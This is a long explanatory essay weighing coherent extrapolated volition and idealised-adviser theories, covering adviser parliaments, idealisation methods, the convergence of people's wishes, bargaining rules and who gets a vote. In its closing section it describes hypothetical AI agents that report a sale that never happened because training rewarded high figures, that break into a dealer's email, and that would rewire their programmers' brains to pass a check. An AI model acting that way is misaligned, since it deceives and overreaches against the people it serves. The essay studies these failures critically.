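The comment apparently by Yudkowsky attributes this to a known human tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from one's current position, and to feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. Suppose, for illustration, that the adviser's life is worth 100, Fred's is worth 60 and being dead is worth 0. When the adviser imagines dropping to Fred's life, he feels the loss of 40 as −80 or worse. If he thinks of being dead as feeling nothing, death looks better to him, even though Fred's life is worth 60 more than death when judged by outcomes. An AI has to remove inconsistencies like this anyway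 to get a usable ranking. It could also give the adviser an accurate model of how Fred experiences his own life.

This seems to answer the worry insofar as it rests on the pain of loss. An adviser could still judge, without distortion, that a life like Fred's falls below the adviser's own standards. Another reader suggests that the adviser would then recommend raising Fred to his level instead of killing him. That would surely please the adviser, but Fred might not want to become him.

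### A parliament of Freds

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply to Sobel by replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. Their AI would simulate many versions of Fred, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and appoint some of them to vote and make trades in the parliament. Freds of different ages can then disagree without anybody having to pick one of them, and no Fred has to live several lives and forget them. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this avoids three of Sobel's four objections, but that the remaining one, "better off dead", plausibly still applies.

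They also list some problems with the parliament. No member has lived every life, so each may misjudge how good his own is. If most of Fred's possible lives would drive him mad, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". An accurate simulation of Fred might also be a person to whom the AI has obligations.

Voting can also fail in a more ordinary way. Suppose the members have to choose between the boat, teaching and the monastery, and split into three equal groups:

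| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Freds | Boat | Teaching | Monastery |
| Middle-aged Freds | Teaching | Monastery | Boat |
| Old Freds | Monastery | Boat | Teaching |

Two thirds of the parliament's members prefer the boat to teaching, two thirds prefer teaching to the monastery, and two thirds prefer the monastery to the boat. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the parliament's form a circle, as the academic's did with his three contracts. Trades might break the circle if one group cares more than the others, but the outcome would then depend on trading rules that somebody has to write.

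### Why should Fred listen?

Even a sane adviser with a clear opinion may have no authority over the person he advises. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, illustrates Rosati's objection with a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. The woman's adviser must be able to empathise with her friends to understand how this makes them feel, and may then want her to be gentler. But she lacks that empathy, so the adviser's wish may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself who loves it would.

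The main attraction of these theories is also the basis for this objection. Loeb started from a person's own motives so that her good would connect with something in her. The more her adviser has to change to understand her options, the weaker that connection becomes.

Rosati also doubts that the adviser could have an opinion at all. Someone choosing between a life of attending to other people's feelings and a life of stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which of her own sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

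Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He calls it an empirical question whether people would care what their advisers wanted. He also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers with complete information, so an adviser who knew everything the actual person is capable of knowing might avoid these objections.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are among the things that motivate her. If the blunt woman hopes to become kinder, her adviser's advice reflects a hope she already has. CEV allows a similar reply, because it extrapolates towards the people we wish we were. But this reply works only if she has that hope. If she is proud of her bluntness, it's hard to see why the adviser's opinion should count for more than a stranger's. Muehlhauser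 and Williamson don't discuss this objection, and their parliament wouldn't help with it, because adding more advisers wouldn't give her a reason to listen to any of them.

David Enoch questioned in 2005 whether these theories have any reason to idealise people. In a passage that Branwen's page quotes, he uses the example of a watch. A watch is supposed to track the time, so its owner has a reason to check the battery. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, any reading would be right and the owner would have no such reason. Enoch argues that theories on which a person's attitudes make things good for her likewise lack this reason to idealise those attitudes.

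Fred's guess about the diamond, like the time on an ordinary watch, can be checked against an independent fact. The diamond is in box B whatever he thinks, so correcting his guess brings him closer to the truth. According to the theories Enoch criticises, no independent fact settles whether Fred should care more about the sea or about his children. Learning more might still change what he cares about, but defenders of these theories need some other reason to call the change a correction.

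### Choosing among idealisations

Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that people's values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and ways of thinking, not stored in a separate list that an AI could leave alone while making the person cleverer and better informed. Idealisation is supposed to turn this mixture into something coherent. These theories define a person's values as whatever the right method of idealisation produces, so nobody can pick the right method by checking that it has preserved those values.

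A commenter on Oleg Trott's *Alignment* (2024), a short proposal for directing a superintelligence, quotes Richard Ngo's remark that "there is no canonical way to scale [a human] up." An infant is an extreme case. Yudkowsky points out that a baby's genes and its parents' minds contain the idea that it will become an ordinary adult, but the baby's own mind does not. An AI that simply enlarged the mind of a six-month-old might produce something very unlike a grown person.

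Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can't explain why, except to say that the patterns are "kind of like happiness". It tells Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake. He can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or gone wrong, and he wonders whether there is even a fact of the matter.

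He also gives a less exotic example, a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do this to him can reasonably call it brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes. If his adviser must have full information, the adviser has to read the novel, but if the adviser may skip books that would change him for the worse, someone has to define "worse".

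So there has to be a way to choose among the possible idealisations, and Carlsmith finds problems with every candidate. A fixed standard such as full information helps people avoid mistakes about how to get what they want, but idealisation is also supposed to settle conflicts between the things they want. Fred's present attitudes could determine the method, but they may be mistaken about methods too. His idealised attitudes could determine it, but that requires a method for idealising those attitudes. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have only as much authority over a person as that person chooses to give them. Fred can learn a lot from what better-informed Freds would say, but he has to decide which of them to listen to.

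### Do Yudkowsky's safeguards help?

Yudkowsky would let Fred's own wishes choose the method, in steps that start from today's Fred. The steps may settle down, but where they settle can depend on where they begin. Suppose w is the chance that any one argument about how to live persuades Fred to put his family before his freedom. In each round he hears three arguments and goes with the majority, and the chance of his siding with family becomes his new w. The chance that at least two of the three favour family is

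w′ = 3w² − 2w³

| Round | A Fred who starts at 0.45 | A Fred who starts at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

After eight rounds, one Fred almost never puts his family first and the other almost always does, and each may well approve of how he got there. The rule is invented, but the commenter who quotes Ngo also cites a reader called Marcello, who raised a similar concern in 2008. He objected that a person's mood on hearing an argument could affect which arguments he came to trust. If so, a bad night's sleep might be enough to move Fred from 0.55 to 0.45.

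Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own criterion. His response was "Okay. Whatever," as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. That's reasonable if several results are good. But if an AI picks one of them, it would be wrong to describe that result as what Fred wanted all along.

Another of his safeguards is to trust short extrapolations more than long ones, measured by how hard the result would be to explain to the person as he is now. This rules out the adviser with a galaxy-sized brain unless there is a good reason to accept it. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world to a volition he didn't understand, but he would want to understand the reason for doing so. The safeguard does less in the case of the novel, because Fred could read it in a weekend. How easily Fred accepts a conclusion also depends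 on who explains it to him, and a skilled speaker can make a bad idea seem obvious. Many small changes can also add up to an enormous one, even if Fred finds each acceptable when he makes it.

Acting only where several methods agree seems more promising. Suppose an AI extrapolates Fred in three separate ways, by giving him more facts, by letting him live fifty more years in good company, and by reducing whatever he dislikes in himself. All three resulting Freds want the box with the diamond, want to hear about the fish, and don't want anyone to poison them. If they disagree about the boat, the AI leaves that decision to Fred.

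Somebody still has to decide which methods count. Hitting Fred on the head would also change his mind, and the methods would agree much less if the AI had to include that. If it could try as many methods as it liked, it could keep going until some set of them agreed. Yudkowsky would therefore let it vary only how far it extrapolates and which of two orders it does the steps in. The methods are also likely to agree most often about things Fred could have told the AI himself, so although the AI would be safer for him, it might not be much wiser than he is.

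Another commenter on Trott's proposal suggests stopping the extrapolation early. He compares it to searching for the lowest point in a landscape that looks like a single valley from far away but has many hollows close up. Someone twice as clever as Fred, with ten times as long to think, might give fairly consistent advice about which way to go, but with unlimited thinking they could end up in any of the hollows. This is only a guess about the shape of human values, but if it is right, an AI would do better to extrapolate Fred only a moderate distance.

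### From a phrase to a computation

The comment apparently by Yudkowsky compares much of this to a philosophy student advising a chess programmer to have the computer make good moves. The programmer needs a test that a computer can apply, such as whether a position is checkmate. A computer can't search every possible game, but the test gives it something definite to approximate. Several people have tried to define one person's reflection just as precisely.

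Paul Christiano published a formalisation of indirect normativity in 2012. It starts with a large amount of data about one person's brain and defines a model of that brain as, roughly, the simplest program that fits the data. It then places the model in an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer, where the simulated person can think as long as she likes, run experiments and get help from copies of herself. The AI's goal is whatever utility function she finally writes down. Running this process would be impossible, but the AI only has to make educated guesses about the result, as a mathematician can about a number that is precisely defined but too hard to calculate. For example, it could be fairly confident from the beginning that she wouldn't choose human extinction.

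Christiano thought of this as a precisely stated goal that might at least not be terrible, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. The simplest program that fits the data might not be a person thinking, and might behave quite differently once in the imaginary environment. If it is a person, spending an immense time there might drive her mad, which is much like Sobel's worry about the adviser. The result could also depend on whose brain it is and what she reads first.

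Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals, first described in 2022, use computer files instead of brain data. A researcher generates a file of random data, the "question". She works for a fixed period, such as a day, and saves a second file, the "answer". The AI's goal is defined in terms of what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a real question. To work this out, the AI must find both files in a mathematical model of the world, swap in the new question, and calculate what she would have written. She can use her answer to pose the next question, so a long chain of imaginary days could add up to many years of thinking.

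She starts every link of the chain as the same person on the same morning, so she has no time to go mad or drift. But she can keep only what she can write down for the next day, which is a serious loss if Sobel is right that people have to live some lives to judge them. The scheme would also fail if the AI located the wrong files, such as copies inside somebody's simulation of her. And it needs an AI that takes a mathematical formula as its goal, which is not how companies build language models.

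Trott proposes telling a very good language model, in plain English rather than with a formula, to do what a particular person would have wanted after considering the matter carefully for a while. The instruction refers to the person as she was before the superintelligence existed, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating her now. Trott argues that the better the AI understands language, the better it will understand the instruction.

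One commenter objected that a model trained only to predict text doesn't follow instructions. It writes whatever would probably come next if the prompt appeared on the internet. Given the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", a good model will write fiction, because no such factory exists, and a better model will do so more reliably. Such a model would also have to invent the wishes of someone who has reflected for years on what a superintelligence should do, since no real text records them. The objection applies less directly to chatbots, which companies also train to follow instructions. But even a chatbot has to decide whether "for a while" means a weekend or fifty years, and what the person reads and who she talks to in that time, because the instruction doesn't specify. The chatbot therefore ends up choosing the idealisation itself.

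Language models can already imitate particular people to some extent. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer questions as each of them. On a standard social survey, the model matched their answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own answers two weeks later. Researchers could check this because they could ask the real people. They could also check a short extrapolation by predicting what someone will think after reading certain arguments and then giving her the arguments. Nobody can check a prediction about fifty years of reflection in that way, and different methods are most likely to disagree on these longer extrapolations.

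### When Fred says no

Suppose an AI tells Fred that on reflection he would give up the boat, but Fred has heard the argument and still wants it. Under Yudkowsky's rule for friends, Fred's stated wish should prevail. Yudkowsky also wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He notes that society makes an exception for parents and children.

But he made the rule for people, who predict badly and like to interfere, and he exempts a powerful AI from it. He still thinks CEV has "no moral authority" and no right to tell people what to believe, and he would feel no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. But it would act whether or not he agreed. He thinks it would hurt people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they would stop working out their own philosophies. He hopes it would limit itself to something like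 first aid and leave the rest to them.

Fred would then be free to disagree with the AI, but he couldn't find out why it acted as it did, or stop it. It's hard to see why he should trust it more than the politician. Yudkowsky can reply that the AI would predict Fred far better than any politician. That would remove one reason for the rule about friends, but Rosati's objection doesn't depend on bad predictions. Even if the AI were right that a wiser Fred would give up the boat, the actual Fred could still ask why the wiser Fred should decide how he lives.

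John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an officer may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. This doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if falling is only a risk, and the man is an adult in his right mind, the officer should warn him and let him decide. Better predictions make it easier to justify stopping a man who doesn't know about the danger, but not one who knows the risk and still wants to cross. A superintelligence would have less excuse than the officer for using force without a warning, because it would nearly always have time to explain.

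If a genie's master insists on a wish that will kill him, the genie can refuse without claiming to know what he really wants. Yudkowsky similarly says, when discussing Fred's plan to murder Steve, that he needn't help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. Refusing to take part requires less justification than acting in someone's name against his protests. But the difference shrinks if one AI controls so much that Fred can't get a boat from anyone else.

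The case for overruling Fred is strongest when he is about to make a mistake he could never regret, such as rewiring his brain for permanent bliss. Making him wait and hear the arguments would interfere less than forbidding it, because he could still go ahead afterwards. But the AI would have to decide when he had heard enough, and it could make him wait forever by never being satisfied.

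## Do different people's considered wishes agree?

Suppose an AI has worked out what Fred and everyone else who lives around his bay would each want on reflection. Under CEV it would act only where those wishes agree, so how much it could do for the village depends on how much people would still disagree after learning more and thinking longer.

### Three kinds of disagreement

The village is arguing about whether to ban fishing for five years. Part of the argument is about facts. Fred opposes the ban because he thinks there are plenty of fish, and he would change his mind if he saw the catch figures. Part of it comes from bad reasoning. The harbourmaster opposes the ban because one boat takes too few fish to matter, and he hasn't noticed that the same is true of every boat in the harbour. The rest is about basic values. One woman would end fishing for good because she cares about the fish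 themselves, while her neighbour thinks a village without fishing boats isn't worth living in. These two could agree on every fact, make no errors of logic, and still disagree about the ban.

Extrapolation should correct Fred and the harbourmaster, but nothing in "knew more" or "thought faster" gives the two neighbours a reason to agree. Yudkowsky expected some help from the clause about being more the people we wished we were, because it weakens impulses that set people against one another. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everybody, so their wishes add up. But two hatreds cancel only if they are about equally strong. If a large group hates a small one, most of the large group's hatred remains.

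### What deliberation does

Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, let researchers observe a small amount of reflection. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing papers. They then bring the participants together, usually for a weekend, to talk in small groups and question experts. Afterwards, the participants answer the same survey questions again.

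In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean used several of these polls to study how people's rankings of policies fit together. The options for the bay might be a full ban, half the present catch, and no limit. If everyone sees these as lying on a line, and likes an option less the further it is from her favourite, nobody will rank the half catch last. Majority votes then can't go in a circle the way they did in the parliament of Freds. List and his colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. The Freds would score two thirds, the lowest possible score with three options, because each option is ranked last by a third of them.

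Scores rose after deliberation, particularly on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants came to share a clearer understanding of what they disagreed about, but they did not generally agree more about which option was best. This shared understanding would help an AI that had to hold a vote, but it wouldn't give CEV more agreement to act on.

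Other experiments are more encouraging. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 registered American voters to discuss five national issues over a long weekend. They reported that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on proposals that had sharply divided them, and thought better of each other afterwards.

An AI can also do the mediating. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments with a total of 5,734 participants. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and an AI drafted a statement for the group, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together. But agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a decision. Everyone in Fred's village might vote for "We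 should protect the bay and support local families", but that wouldn't settle whether he may go fishing.

In 2025 Andrew Konya and colleagues described a similar process with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side accepted, which is impressive given that it took place during a war. However, peacebuilders are more committed to peace than most Israelis and Palestinians, so the wider public might agree less.

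All this is weak evidence about whether people would agree after full extrapolation. A weekend gives people some facts and arguments, but it doesn't give them fifty more years of growing up or make them more like the people they wish they were. People who still disagree on Sunday evening might agree after decades. People who agree might be going along with a friendly group, or might have corrected their factual mistakes without yet reaching their deeper differences. The organisers also choose the questions, which are about things like taxes and immigration rather than how human beings should change themselves.

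### Ten metres and a hundred miles

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that people probably would not converge on the right values even under reasonably good conditions. It accepts that much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences for society. It also accepts that people with very different outlooks value health, wealth and freedom, but these things help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both vote to build a hospital. With enough technology, the first might aim for a state of constant bliss in which people want hardly anything, which the second might consider a disaster.

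Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government put heavy pressure on it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president received a revelation that Mormons should give up the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Besides, people have hardly begun to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same place. After ten metres the walkers will be close together whichever way each is going, so their closeness is little guide to where they will be after 100 miles. Two walkers whose directions differ by only 10 degrees will be less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

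Many societies have changed their views on slavery, democracy and the status of women in the same direction. This moral progress could be evidence that there is something for everyone to converge on, but the essay offers other explanations. The change may have come from a single wave of liberal ideas that history could easily have gone without, or from an industrial economy that happened to reward liberal societies. Neither influence would keep pushing societies in that direction after AI had replaced human labour.

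Its main argument applies whether or not moral questions have true answers. If they do, the truth may be so strange that people who found it would not want to act on it. If they don't, nothing makes people with different starting points end up agreeing.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes CEV will lead to the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree on the right values in enough detail to get most of what the future could offer. A more modest version of CEV could work with much less agreement, perhaps just enough for the first aid Yudkowsky had in mind. He expected wishes to converge most where the need was most obvious. For example, the believer in bliss and her critic both want to survive the century.

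CEV also extrapolates people as if they "had grown up farther together", which should bring their wishes closer than extrapolating each person separately. But the Mormons also grew closer to their neighbours. An AI simulating the village for fifty years would have to tell whether people came to agree because they had persuaded one another or because some had given in.

### Acting on what is left

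Where people still disagree, CEV leaves matters alone, as in Arbital's example of pizza toppings. A method that finds no agreement even about the paperclips is probably flawed. If humanity turned out not to want anything coherent, Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to have the AI answer an easier question instead.

We can reasonably blame the method if it misses people's wish not to become paperclips, because we have good independent evidence of that wish. Rejecting methods until one found that humanity agreed about, say, democracy would be less reasonable. If we treat every failure to find agreement as a fault in the method, we can't use the method to learn whether people agree.

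Pizza is also unusually easy to leave alone because everyone can order their own, whereas the village has only one bay. If the AI does nothing because the neighbours disagree about fishing, the boats go out as usual, and the neighbour who wants fishing to continue gets her way until the fish are gone. Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial agreement followed by some kind of trade or compromise is the likeliest route to a very good future. The AI needs a rule for bargaining to follow that route.

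### A lottery that rewards cruelty

Arbital's intended rule comes from Bostrom's parliament, which he designed for a single person torn between moral theories. Arbital applies it to disagreements among billions of people. Each person gets a delegate who bargains on her behalf. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would make one of them dictator, with equal chances for all, although nobody holds the lottery.

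The imaginary lottery is meant to protect minorities. A 51% majority that is certain to win has no reason to offer the other 49% anything. If it thinks one of the 49% might become dictator, it will make concessions to influence what that person would do. Arbital's version was intended to let a small group that cares intensely about animals protect them from a majority that cares only slightly.

Cederborg's objection, which Yudkowsky accepted in 2023, is that the lottery does even more for people who want to hurt others. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else deserves to suffer. Yudkowsky's reply puts numbers on the problem. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population. For everyone else, a good future is worth +1, the fanatics' future is worth −100, and getting nothing is worth 0.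 If any other dictator would bring about the good future, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

Getting nothing is better than −0.01, so the delegates of the 99% would let the fanatics have everything in return for a promise not to hurt anybody.

The fanatics get better terms the more harm they want to do:

| Value of the fanatics' future to the others | Value of the lottery to the others | The others would accept |
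|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | Most of a good future, but no less |
| −100 | −0.01 | Nothing at all |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | A future nearly as bad as −99 |

The last row is closest to Cederborg's own example. The majority agrees to a terrible punishment because the alternative is a small chance of a far worse one. Even one fanatic in a million has the same power as the 1% in the middle row if the threatened future is worth about −1,000,000, and a superintelligence would be good at thinking of such futures.

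This hardly matters in the setting Bostrom designed the parliament for. A person may be unsure whether to follow Kant or Mill, but neither theory counts the suffering of the other's followers as good.

Some readers who commented on Cederborg's post were less worried than Yudkowsky. One thought that true fanatics are rare, that advocates of eternal torture are confused and would give up the idea on reflection, and that future minds might be built so that their capacity for suffering isn't much greater than their capacity for enjoyment. If that last point held and the worst future were worth only −1, the lottery would be worth 0.98, and the fanatics would get almost nothing.

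Cederborg replied that the rule gives the most influence to whoever has the most lasting determination to hurt others, whichever population the AI starts from. This seems right. The parliament avoids this problem only if every wish to hurt others rests on an error of fact or reasoning and so disappears under extrapolation, since even a few that remain could be enough to cause it.

### Other starting points

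In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) points out that removing the lottery, the obvious repair, brings back the secure majority. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and mildly prefer that the other 49% suffer. In ordinary politics they wouldn't act on this, because it would start a civil war. With a superintelligence on their side, they could do it without harm to themselves, and any rule that always picks the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote would give them what they want.

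Adding up the strength of people's wishes raises a different problem. The AI first has to put everyone on a common scale, and one suggestion is to rescale each person's scores to have a variance (a standard measure of spread) of 1. If an ordinary villager likes half of the options and dislikes the other half, the gap between her good and bad options is then 2. Cederborg's Bob likes only one option and considers all the others equally worthless. Because he is so hard to please, his gap is about √N when there are N options, whichever one he likes. He can therefore outvote 100 ordinary people once there are more than about 40,000 options, and an AI choosing the design of its own successor would have vastly more than that.

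An AI might instead make only Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave nobody worse off by their own standards. There are none in a population of billions. If one person can't bear to see sinners prosper and another can't bear to see believers prosper, the AI can't improve anyone's life without making one of those two worse off. Doing nothing would also upset somebody.

Cederborg suggests limiting which wishes count. A wish about Steve would count only if it showed concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. Fred's hatred of Steve would then not count, and the fanatics would have nothing to threaten people with. Cederborg considers some protection of this kind necessary but not sufficient, and he thinks an AI with it would no longer be doing what "humanity" wants, so it would not be a version of CEV.

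The rule works well for plain malice. It is less clear how it applies to an inquisitor who believes that pain will save Steve's soul, because the inquisitor is concerned for Steve's well-being as he understands it. Somebody would have to define well-being, and people disagree about that too.

### If most people are selfish

Most people aren't fanatics, but they might be selfish. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of humanity cared about being nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might well vote to let anyone with a computer use it however they like, including to create and torture conscious beings, since the victims would have no vote. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in advance, because programmers who adjust CEV until it gives the result they want might as well not use it.

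Arbital later proposed a compromise. It gives a limited veto to the people who contributed to the project:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone. It also extrapolates the contributors separately, weighted by how much they contributed, and asks this second group to accept or reject the result.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of people's wishes that would disregard everybody else if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this result too.
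3. If they reject that as well, the AI shuts down safely and the programmers think again.

The contributors must decide only whether a result is too horrible to allow, so they can't reject one just to get another they would like better. The AI also deletes any worries the extrapolated people have about the check, so that those worries don't affect the result.

The justification for the second step is that a selfish man can hardly complain that the contributors disregarded him, since he would have disregarded them too. The veto is also limited, since it allows a choice between only three outcomes, the same number Yudkowsky had allowed programmers to try.

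But the check protects people only from outcomes that the contributors find horrible. If the contributors are selfish too, they will approve of a selfish result. Their wishes also have to be combined by some rule, and if that rule were the lottery, a single fanatic among a hundred contributors would have the same power as the fanatics in Cederborg's example. The check is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's habit of asking what he would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do. Those programmers would be the contributors to their own project, and they might find a future in which people are free to leave Islam too horrible to allow.

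### Who gets a vote

The tortured computer minds have no vote because CEV extrapolates only human beings who are alive when it starts. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- If we ought to care about animals, extrapolated humans will realise this and protect them. If we are wrong about animals, giving them votes makes the mistake hard to undo.
- Nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want. It might want to rule over the other animals.
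- Animals aren't building the AI or allowing others to build it, and they won't get angry if it ignores them.

Arbital admits that the first two would equally justify the programmers in extrapolating only themselves, so the argument depends mostly on the third. "Everyone now alive" is a simple group that people might agree on without a fight, and it includes everyone who takes part in politics today. Arbital also points out that the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't object to being left out.

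However, Arbital also includes babies and tribes that have never heard of AI, who can't protest either. It says that ignoring powerless living people would be the act of a jerk, that these people will have to live in the resulting future, and that their relatives might take offence. The first two reasons also apply to pigs, at least for anyone who thinks pigs matter.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Moret imagines a "men-CEV" that extrapolates only men's wishes. After enough reflection, men might come to care about women's interests as much as their own, and women might then do perfectly well. Hardly anyone would accept the proposal, though, because women would be relying on men's reflection turning out that way. Moret argues that CEV puts every animal or artificial mind that can feel in the same position. He thinks their position is worse,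 because people already treat animals much more cruelly than men would probably treat women after reflecting.

The harm could be enormous. A civilisation that spread through space could take wild animals and their suffering to other planets, run detailed simulations full of suffering minds, or build AI systems from parts that can feel pain. Moret would therefore have the AI extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, though he says other considerations, including practical ones, might outweigh these reasons.

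*Which is better for sentient beings*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more hopeful view of ordinary CEV. It puts the probability that an AI permanently committed to something like CEV would be good for non-human beings at more than 75%, on the grounds that concern for everything that can feel is a natural extension of what people already value. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't really contradict Moret, whose argument needs only a chance of disaster too large to ignore, which a probability of 75% leaves room for. Moorhouse and MacAskill add, as a reason for caution, that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups who spoke up for themselves, which chickens can't do.

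Giving animals votes would still be a strange way to protect them. It is hard to say what a six-month-old baby would want if it knew more, and harder to say what a hen would want. Factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, so if every vote counted equally, animals might outvote humans on the future of the human race. An AI could give animals' suffering a fixed weight without extrapolating their wishes, but then the programmers would be building in one of their own moral principles, which CEV is supposed to avoid.

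People would disagree about whether to give each living person equal weight. A commenter on the Arbital page imagines five people arguing about it. Alice wants equal votes for the living. Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, thinks votes should follow people's present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count everyone who has ever lived, and the dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The commenter doesn't think any of these options is so obvious that people would agree on it without a quarrel.

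He compares the choice to one faced by someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wants to be fair. She could divide all wealth equally or leave it where it is, and people would have reasonable complaints about either. A much richer world would ease the dispute for people who just want a comfortable life. It would do less for people who care what happens to the world as a whole, since they can't all have the world they want.

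### Combining wishes as they are

In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an alternative called "coherent aggregated volition", which leaves out the extrapolation. The AI would look for a consistent, reasonably simple set of goals and beliefs that is supported by evidence and is as close as possible, on average, to the ones people have now.

This way, the AI doesn't have to predict anybody's next fifty years, and nobody has to choose between different idealised versions of Fred. Researchers could also check with people that the AI had described their wishes correctly.

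The drawback is that it starts from wishes based on mistaken beliefs. The AI would know the truth about the fish, but it would still give full weight to Fred's opposition to the ban, even though Fred would drop that opposition if he saw the figures. Staying close to everyone's wishes on average can also produce a compromise that serves no one. If half the village wants a ban and half wants no limit, the nearest goal might be to halve the catch, which might still empty the bay.

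Goertzel's method also leaves the programmers to decide whose wishes to include, how much weight to give each person, and what to do with the man who wants everyone else to suffer. Under CEV, he might at least change his mind before the AI counted his wishes.

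## Does an AI that understands what is meant act on it?

Even a perfect account of what the villagers want is useless if the AI that produced it then does something else. The same is true of a single request. Suppose Fred asks an AI agent to sell his diamond for the best price it can get. It could let him down in three ways:

- It misreads the wish. It takes "best price" to mean the largest number and accepts $90,000, payable over sixty years.
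- It reads the wish correctly and doesn't pursue it. It knows that Fred wants money in the bank, but its training rewarded high figures in sales reports, so it records a sale that never happened.
- It pursues the wish past what he authorised. It gets him an excellent price by breaking into a dealer's email to see how much she would pay.

Fred could have prevented the sixty-year sale by wording his request better. Better wording might not have prevented the invented sale, because the agent already knew what he meant. Long before such agents existed, people argued about whether a very capable AI could behave this way.

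### Too clever to misunderstand

In 2012 Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that such stories contradict themselves. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed the drip as the way to make humanity happy, so it's odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing something similar.

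The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI, trained to recognise smiling faces, that fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy and too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

Loosemore imagines the programmers objecting that the AI's reasoning sometimes goes wrong, and that a plan which horrifies the people it is meant to please looks like an example. The story works only if the AI dismisses this objection. He calls the assumption behind this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which holds that once the system has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it suspect its own reasoning. But he argues that a superintelligence would know that many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors,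 and that it has to cut its searches short, so some conclusions depend on where it happened to stop. Loosemore thinks no intelligent system could know all this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question.

Loosemore also discusses a safeguard called "checking code", which would compare the AI's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them.

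Loosemore concludes that an AI that noticed the contradiction in its design would probably repair it by turning itself into a "swarm relaxation intelligence". In this design, a great many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and no single statement of a goal determines everything. Loosemore thinks human minds work this way, so he counts about seven billion working examples of this design and none of the rigid, logical kind.

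### A belief is not a goal

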